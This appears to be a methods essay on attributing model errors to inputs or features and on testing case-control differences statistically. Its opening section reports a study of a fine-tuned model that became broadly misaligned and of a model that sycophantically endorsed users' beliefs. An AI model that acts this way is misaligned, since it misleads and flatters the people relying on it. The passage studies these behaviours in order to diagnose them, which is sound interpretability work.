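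A language model writes whole passages, so the behaviour under investigation may not be a choice between two labels. The OpenAI study *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compared unwanted completions with acceptable ones that the same model wrote for the same prompts.

They attributed these completions to internal features rather than to words. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large set (typically 2 million in the team's work). Many latents correspond to something a person can recognise, and because all prompts share the same latents, the team can average each latent's score over many examples.

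The study covers two models:

- OpenAI had fine-tuned one model to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned in other areas too. The team collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions.
- The other model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The team collected 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions.

For each latent at each token of the prompt, the attribution to a completion is

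δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

The activation at that token is a, and the reference, ā, is the average activation over a large collection of prompts. The latent's direction is d, and g is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to the activation. The score estimates how much the loss would rise, making the completion less probable, if the latent's value returned to its average.

Suppose a latent has a value of 3 on a prompt and an average of 1. If the unwanted completion's loss falls by 0.5 for each unit the latent increases, its δ is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. If the acceptable completion's loss falls by only 0.1 per unit, its δ is 0.2. The attribution difference is 0.8, so the latent promotes the unwanted completion more than the acceptable one.

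Both completions follow the same prompt, so the model's activations on the prompt are identical. With g′ as the gradient for the acceptable completion, the attribution difference is therefore

−((g − g′) · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Only the gradients differ between the two completions. The difference between these gradients shows how the latent affects the log-probability of the unwanted completion relative to the acceptable one, like a logit difference for whole passages. The team averaged the result over the prompt's tokens and all the pairs, then selected the 100 latents with the largest values.

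The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's actual value and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the formula works poorly where a function has levelled off, a weakness that integrated gradients addresses.

### Comparing attribution with activation

The team compared this list with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. Latents on either list might correlate with the behaviour without causing it, so the team tested both lists by steering the models as they wrote. They subtracted a latent's direction from the misaligned model's activations to see whether its behaviour improved, and added it to the aligned model's activations to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions.

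In both case studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could change the behaviour in either direction, and the average change was larger. The team also showed the typical range of effects from steering with random latents, which is an important control because disturbing a model's activations in any direction can change its output.

The steering results are good evidence that many of the selected latents can influence the behaviour, but they don't show that attribution alone made the list better. One list uses attributions from pairs of completions by a single model, and the other uses activations from two models, so the lists differ in both what is measured and what is compared. The completions in a pair share a prompt, so there is no activation difference to measure on the prompt. One could separate the two factors by computing attributions for both models and ranking the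 latents by how much their attributions differ.

The same latent topped the attribution lists in both case studies. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, more than any other latent on either list. The tokens most closely aligned with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and adding it made the text provocative and aggressive. The team calls it the "provocative" feature and finds it surprising that one feature affects such different behaviours.

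Tone could explain part of this. Pairing holds the prompt constant but not the style, length or subject of the completions. If unwanted completions tend to be more dramatic than acceptable ones, the attribution difference will favour a latent for drama even if the harmful content has another cause. Steering does not fully rule this out, because adding the latent makes the text more provocative, which the grader may count as misalignment. Useful extra controls would be pairs in which both completions are calm but only one is harmful, and pairs in which both are harmless but only one is dramatic.

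Pairing also limits the study to prompts that produce both acceptable and unwanted completions, since each comparison needs one of each. If the probability of an unwanted completion is p, the chance that n samples include both kinds is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten samples, this is 99.8% when p is 0.5, 40% when p is 0.95 and 1% when p is 0.999.

The pairs therefore come mainly from prompts where the model sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't. The latents that determine the outcome on these prompts may not be the ones that make the model misbehave every time on other prompts. Those other prompts may be the most worrying. An investigator could compare them with similar prompts that produce acceptable answers, but then the prompts would differ as well as the answers.

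### Wrong tokens and correcting tokens

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower contrast to study failures by small Qwen3 language models on four benchmarks. The researchers looked for the earliest token at which an output went wrong, then for a token that would have corrected it. They computed an attribution map for the wrong token's logit minus the correcting token's logit, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for language models.

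In one example, a user asked for an itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have avoided the mistake. In its map, the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, meaning the instruction did not count against writing a comma. In a larger model's map, the word had a clear negative score.

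The team used four other language models to propose the wrong token in each failure, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. Substituting the correcting token had to recover the correct answer. The team also required a logit gap above 1, meaning the model assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the correcting one. This excludes gaps so small that rounding could reverse them.

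| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | Removed for lack of a wrong token | Removed for lack of a correcting token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 0% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% | 5% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 43.3% | 36.8% |

The logit requirement removed 13.3% of the MATH failures and very few on the other benchmarks. Finding a correcting token was the main obstacle on three benchmarks, but on EvalPlus the team excluded more failures because it could not identify a wrong token.

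The percentages in the table imply about 55 usable failures on IFEval, 53 on EvalPlus and 37 on MATH, but an appendix describes 21, 19 and 17 as the complete set. It is therefore unclear how many cases some of the results are based on.

Findings about the usable failures may not apply to the 59% to 83% that the team could not use. If a model misunderstands a problem from the beginning, there may be no single token that would correct its answer. As with the OpenAI pairs, the method therefore favours cases where the model was capable of a good answer, although the logit requirement also excludes the nearest misses.

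Tan and colleagues sorted the usable failures into three outcomes:

- *Visible in the input map.* The scores of the prompt's tokens suggest a reason for the error, such as too little weight on an instruction. Most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus were of this kind.
- *Visible only in the attribution graph*, which traces how scores pass between tokens and layers. In one failure, the correct "<<" competed with the wrong "First", and the graph showed the evidence for "<<" overtaking its rival in a middle layer before losing in later ones.
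- *Not explained by either.* A substantial fraction of the MATH failures fell here. In one, the model wrote the wrong next digit after computing (1.0175)²⁰ as approximately 1.4, and neither analysis showed where the arithmetic went wrong.

In the explained failures, the model most often gave too little weight to relevant tokens. Deciding what counts as too little requires judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on the outcome in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Agreement on EvalPlus later reached 88%.

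The annotators also knew that they were looking at errors. A map of a correct answer might give an instruction just as little weight, so maps of successes on similar prompts would help show how specific the pattern is to errors. The team did run a test that doesn't depend on judgement. In 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens made the model abandon the wrong token every time. Scoring tokens with a plain gradient instead meant hiding 3.7, and this worked in 97% of cases. But the team did not compare these results with hiding random tokens, and a model that abandons the wrong token may not choose a correct one.

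### Relaxing the contrast

Since the search for a correcting token excludes so many failures, the team tested whether a less strict contrast would work. They constructed three additional token pairs for each of 12 randomly chosen failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens with the largest positive scores matched those from the original pair. The team suggests that the requirement could be relaxed, though they kept it for their main analysis.

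This is much more overlap than chance would produce. For a prompt of 54 tokens, the average on IFEval, two random sets of ten tokens would share about two. However, some overlap was inevitable if the additional pairs kept the same wrong token. The maps of "A minus B" and "A minus C" both contain the map of A, so tokens that strongly support A will tend to rank highly in both.

Suppose three words score 5, 4 and 1 for the wrong token. They score 0, 0 and 2 for one alternative, and 1, 0 and 3 for another. Subtracting the alternative's scores gives 5, 4 and −1 in the first case, and 4, 4 and −2 in the second. The first two words have positive differences both times, mainly because they support the wrong token. The third word favours the alternatives, so its difference is negative and a list of the largest positive differences omits it.

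The 12 failures also had an original pair to compare with, so they had presumably met the strict requirement. The test therefore provides little evidence about the failures that relaxing the requirement would add. A better check would include failures without a correcting token and compare negative as well as positive scores.

### Comparing larger models on the same failures

Tan and colleagues then tested larger models on the IFEval failures of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the gap between the wrong and correcting tokens usually shrank or turned negative. A negative gap means that the model scored the correcting token higher. The team interprets these results as evidence that larger models fix the smaller model's failures.

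Larger models probably do fix many of these failures, but because the cases were chosen for the first model's failures, regression to the mean would make any different model look better on them. Suppose two equally good models each have an average gap of −2 over all comparable decisions, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 between their gaps. If the chosen failures have an average gap of 3 in the first model, the expected gap in the second is −2 + 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 0.5.

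The choice of correcting token may add to this effect. When the smallest model's ten most probable tokens included no suitable alternative, the team searched the ten most probable tokens of a larger model, such as the one with 1.7 billion parameters. This favours alternatives that the larger model already ranks highly.

The comparison between the two larger models is more convincing because the team did not choose the failures from either of them. Many gaps shrank further between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models. Another check would be to choose failures from the largest model and test the smallest model on them. If selection alone explained the shrinking gaps, those failures would also look milder in the smallest model.

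The same problem affects the team's study of training. They chose failures from a checkpoint of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and followed them through later checkpoints. One of the largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, right after selection, when regression to the mean would be strongest. A later fall between steps 8,000 and 10,000 is harder to explain this way. Choosing the failures at one checkpoint and starting the comparison at the next would remove much of the bias.

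Tan and colleagues also report that scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far became more negative in larger models, which they regard as evidence that the improvements are genuine. But relevance propagation divides the logit difference among the inputs, so when the difference falls from 3 to −3, the total score has to fall too, at least roughly. The version used here does not preserve the total exactly, and the maps leave out special tokens that often have large scores. Even so, the team describes the negative totals in larger models as reflecting the corrected logit difference.

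For the same reason, it isn't surprising that only the corrected failures had negative scores. A failure counts as corrected when the logit difference turns negative, so the totals largely follow from how the two groups were defined.

The scores for each part of the prompt are more informative than their total. Suppose two larger models both have a logit difference of −3. In one, the instruction scores −3 and everything else scores 0. In the other, the instruction scores 0, the rest of the request scores −1 and the answer so far scores −2. Only the first model's map supports the idea that the model avoids the error by following the instruction.

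The team's results contain some evidence of this kind. The instruction's average score was not negative in the smallest Qwen3 model but was clearly negative in the larger ones. During Olmo's early training, however, the fall came mainly from the rest of the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's score declined more steadily. Comparing maps with the same logit difference would show whether these changes go beyond the improvement in the output itself.

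## Measuring and testing the difference between cases and controls

After choosing suitable controls, an investigator still has to measure how the maps differ between cases and controls and judge whether chance could easily explain the difference. Many mistakes at this stage come from making decisions after seeing the maps. The best protection is to make those decisions beforehand, then test the resulting claim on examples nobody has looked at.

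### A procedure for the comparison

Suppose an investigator suspects that the background makes a model mislabel huskies as wolves. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question and a result that would count against the suspicion. For example, do maps highlight the background more often in huskies mislabelled as wolves than in correctly labelled huskies? If the rates are about equal, the maps don't support the suspicion.
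2. Fix the selection rule for both groups, such as 20 random examples of each from a test set.
3. Choose the attribution method, explained quantity, region, measure and statistical test. The background could be everything outside an outline of the dog, drawn by someone who hasn't seen the maps.
4. If people will judge the maps, mix the two groups together and remove anything that reveals which predictions were wrong, including file names.
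5. Record every excluded example, with its group and the reason. Whoever decides on exclusions shouldn't know the group either.
6. Set aside a second sample of errors and controls, and leave it unopened until the first sample has produced a definite claim.

If raters don't know which maps are cases and which are controls, their expectations can't create a difference between the groups, but careless mistakes can still obscure a real one. If raters misjudge one map in five at random, a true difference of 35 percentage points shrinks to 21 on average. Calculating region share with a program avoids this problem and keeps more information than a yes-or-no judgement.

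An investigator with no specific hypothesis can explore the first sample freely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework because such work aims to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The investigator then tests any resulting hypotheses on the second sample.

### Fourteen errors and seven controls

Suppose the maps highlight a feature in 14 of 20 errors and 7 of 20 correctly classified controls. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.056. This is the fraction of all the ways of dividing the 40 maps into two groups of 20 that would produce a difference at least this large in either direction.

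This evidence of a difference is weak and fragile. If the investigator discards one of the seven highlighted controls as too blurred, the p-value falls to 0.026. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers can exploit such flexibility to turn a p-value of 0.06 into a publishable 0.04. A record of exclusions lets readers check whether the result depends on one photograph.

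The errors also tend to have higher confidence than the controls:

| | Errors with the feature highlighted | Controls with the feature highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Low confidence | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| All | 14 of 20 (70%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

At high confidence, the rates are identical. To adjust for confidence, the investigator can reweight the controls to match the errors, 75% of which have high confidence:

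0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

The gap between errors and controls falls from 35 points to 5, so most of the original gap comes from the two groups' different mixes of confidence levels, at least in this sample.

The adjusted gap depends on a handful of photographs, because each of the five high-confidence controls now carries 15% of the total weight. The gap would be −10 points if one more of their maps had highlighted the feature, and 20 points if one fewer had. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −28 to 38 points, which includes both no difference and the original 35 points.

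The gap also depends on the choice of weights. Reweighting the errors to match the controls gives 50% against 35%, a gap of 15 points, because it puts more weight on the low-confidence photographs, where the rates differ. The difference among those photographs is based on two highlighted errors and three highlighted controls.

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the difference between cases and controls. With Fisher's test and a threshold of 0.05, about 36 examples per group give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 35%. Detecting a difference between 70% and 65% with the same probability takes about 1,400 per group.

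A larger sample wouldn't settle whether to adjust for confidence at all. If the feature causes errors by raising the model's confidence, the adjustment is a form of overmatching and removes part of the effect. The investigator should report the gap between cases and controls with and without the adjustment, and explain which one answers the question they wrote down.

### Choosing a test

When investigators draw errors and controls separately, they can use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels "error" and "control" among all the examples, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. For yes-or-no results, Fisher's test calculates the p-value exactly, without random shuffling. The shuffling method also works for region share.

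Suppose the background's share is 50%, 40% and 35% in three errors, and 30%, 20% and 10% in three controls. There are 20 ways to choose which three examples to call errors. Only the actual split and its reverse give a difference this large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three examples per group, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than this.

If each error has its own matched controls, the shuffling should stay within each matched set, because shuffling across sets would ignore the matching. An error with four controls forms a set of five, and each shuffle picks one of the five at random to call the error. In the example of 14 errors and 7 controls, the investigator can allow for confidence in the same way. Shuffling labels separately within the high-confidence and low-confidence groups gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.67, compared with 0.056 before allowing for confidence.

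McNemar's test suits yes-or-no results from pairs, such as an error and its single matched control. It uses only the pairs in which the two results differ. If the feature has no connection with errors, the "yes" in each of these pairs is equally likely to come from the error or the control.

The same totals of 14 and 7 can come from quite different pairs:

| Pairs in which the feature is highlighted in | Closely matched pairs | Loosely matched pairs |
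|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 2 |
| The error only | 8 | 12 |
| The control only | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 1 |
| Two-sided p-value (exact McNemar test) | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Reporting only "14 of 20 against 7 of 20" for paired data leaves out the information readers need to test the difference. For region share, a paired test randomly swaps the two values within each pair.

All these tests treat the network as fixed, so a small p-value supports a claim about this network and examples like those in the sample. A claim about a training method or an architecture requires several separately trained networks, and the sample size is then the number of networks.

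### Why pixels are not separate observations

A map of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 scores, so 40 maps contain about two million. Scores from the same photograph are dependent because its pixels share the same dog, lighting and prediction, so the maps do not provide two million independent observations. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010), Lazic uses the term pseudoreplication for treating dependent observations as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%.

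Counting pixels from the same photograph as separate observations can make a chance difference look highly significant. Suppose the average background score varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20, and happens to be 4 points higher in 20 errors than in 20 controls. The standard error of the difference is about 6.3, so a difference of 4 could easily arise by chance. If each background has 1,000 pixels, all with about the same score, and the investigator counts each pixel separately, there are 20,000 observations per group. The standard error falls to 0.2, which puts the same difference 20 standard errors from zero.

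The simplest remedy is to reduce each map to one number, such as the background's region share, before running the test. Sometimes even the example is too small a unit. The 172 brain scans that Böhle and colleagues used came from 60 people, and two scans of the same person are likely to have similar maps. The investigator can then average the results for each person, or keep all of a person's scans together when shuffling labels. The same applies to frames from one video, or to many prompts written from one template.

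### Testing many regions

An investigator who doesn't know which region matters might divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and test each cell. With a threshold of 0.05 and no real differences, about 2.5 of the 49 cells will appear significant on average. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or 92%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many components of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Without correction for the number of tests, some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers do not expect these weak correlations to survive a standard correction.

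The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/49, or about 0.001. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring cells have similar scores. A permutation test can account for this similarity because it shuffles the case and control labels but keeps each map intact. For each shuffle, the investigator calculates the difference in all 49 cells and records only the largest. A difference calculated with the original labels counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

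Analysis choices add tests, as extra regions do. Combining four attribution methods, three reference inputs and two measures produces 24 analyses of a single region. Even researchers who know about the problem may not correct for this. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 brain-imaging studies, found that each reported between 1 and 64 analyses and that none corrected for the number.

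### Circular analysis

Suppose an investigator averages the maps of the errors and the controls, notices that the lower left corner differs most, and tests that corner on the same photographs. The test is circular because it tests the same difference that led the investigator to choose the corner. In the grid with no real differences, the cell with the largest difference would pass an ordinary test at 0.05 about 92% of the time. The same cell would pass about 5% of the time on new photographs.

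In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use "double dipping" to mean selecting part of a dataset and then analysing that part with the same data. This distorts the result unless the result would be independent of the selection if there were no real effect. They examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to tell. They don't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some claims didn't depend on the circular analysis and some distortions may have been small.

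One of their experiments shows how large the distortion can be. People in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain) that responded differently between conditions, and only then split the data into training and test halves. Using the selected voxels, a simple classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the type of judgement with over 90% accuracy.

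When the team ran the same analysis on random numbers, they got equivalent results. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated the effect for the kind of object and produced a false one for the judgement. Dividing the data had not prevented this, because the team had used both halves to select the voxels.

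A second experiment simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. The team located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, then compared A with B inside it. Although A and B did not truly differ, 20 of 100 simulations gave a p-value below 0.05. The selection had located a truly active region, but at its edge it favoured voxels where noise had raised the activity in A.

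The same bias can affect attribution maps even when the highlighted region is meaningful. If an investigator draws the region around whatever the maps for the errors highlight, its outline will follow chance features of those maps, and the controls will tend to have a lower share of attribution inside it. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* treats defining a region in one group and then comparing that group with another as a major limitation. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, forming subgroups or removing outliers after looking at the data can also make an analysis circular.

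Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend first considering a whole-brain analysis that corrects for multiple tests. The equivalent for attribution maps is to test every cell and apply the same kind of correction. If researchers need to select a region, they can use a criterion unrelated to the result, such as anatomy, or select the region with one part of the data and test it with another. For photographs, they can use an outline of the dog or the snow instead of anatomy.

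Choosing the region that is brightest on average across both groups can bias the comparison when the groups differ in size. With 20 errors and 200 controls, the average map of the errors is noisier. If the investigator gives the two average maps equal weight, the brightest region will tend to be one where noise raised the errors' scores. Giving all 220 photographs equal weight removes this bias if the scores vary equally in both groups.

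New methods can make the search for a region more systematic. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) adapts Grad-CAM to explain a difference between two populations of images. It traces a test statistic, rather than a class logit, back to the last convolutional layer of an encoder, a network that turns images into features. A map made this way from errors and controls could suggest where the two groups of photographs differ. The investigator would still need new photographs to test the region, and a separate experiment to find out whether the classifier uses it.

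### Selective inference for a single map

A doctor with only one brain scan and one saliency map has no second sample, and can't use half of the scan to choose a region and the other half to test it. Selective inference deals with this by including the choice of region in the calculation of the p-value. Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, in *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2020), developed the approach for networks that divide an image into regions.

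Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, extended selective inference to class activation maps. They treat a scan as an unknown true image plus random noise, and define the salient region as the pixels whose map score exceeds a threshold. They compare the region's average brightness with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. The null hypothesis is that the two averages would be equal without the noise.

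An ordinary, or "naive", test ignores the fact that the noise helped determine the region. The selective test considers only versions of the noise that would have produced the same region. To make this manageable, it varies the size of the brightness difference, holds the rest of the data fixed, and finds every value at which the network would still highlight exactly the same pixels.

If the observed difference is 2.2 standard errors, the naive two-sided p-value is 0.028. But suppose the network would have highlighted this region only if the difference exceeded 2 standard errors. When noise alone produces a difference above 2 standard errors, that difference exceeds 2.2 about 61% of the time. The selective p-value is therefore 0.61, and the difference is unsurprising given that the network highlighted the region.

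On 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, the selective test kept the false-positive rate at the intended 5%, while the naive test exceeded it. A Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives but detected the fewest real signals, because it corrects for all 2ⁿ possible regions in an image with n pixels, or about 18 billion billion for 64 pixels. In one brain scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was 0.00 and the selective one 0.78. In a scan with a tumour, both were below 0.001. These scans are illustrations and don't establish an error rate for real patients.

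Later work has extended the method to other networks:

- Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, compare the brightness inside and outside the region that a transformer attends to. For a tumour-free scan, the naive p-value was 0.000 and the selective one 0.801.
- Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *si4onnx*, provide software that runs these tests on many kinds of network. Users can compare a region with the rest of the image, with its immediate surroundings or with a reference image.
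- Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, test maps of brain-wave recordings. In simulations with 1,000 graphs per setting, the selective test again held false positives at 5%, and it detected more real signals than a Bonferroni correction.

The guarantee assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution and that the researchers know how it varies or estimate this from separate data. Nishino and colleagues found that false positives stayed close to 5% when the noise was not normal. The exact calculation requires a network built from piecewise linear operations, such as convolutions and ReLU. Transformers don't meet this condition, so Shiraishi and colleagues search a fine grid of values instead. Larger networks and inputs take longer to test.

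A more serious limitation for diagnosing errors is that these tests measure properties of the image, not whether the network relies on them. A significant result means that the highlighted pixels differ in brightness from the comparison pixels. The test may well be significant when a map wrongly highlights bright snow that the network ignores. It may also find nothing when the network correctly relies on the texture of fur that is as bright as its surroundings, though an investigator could first apply a filter that picks out texture.

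These tests also do not compare errors with correct predictions. An investigator with a collection of both can usually avoid selective inference by choosing the region using some of the photographs and testing it on the rest.
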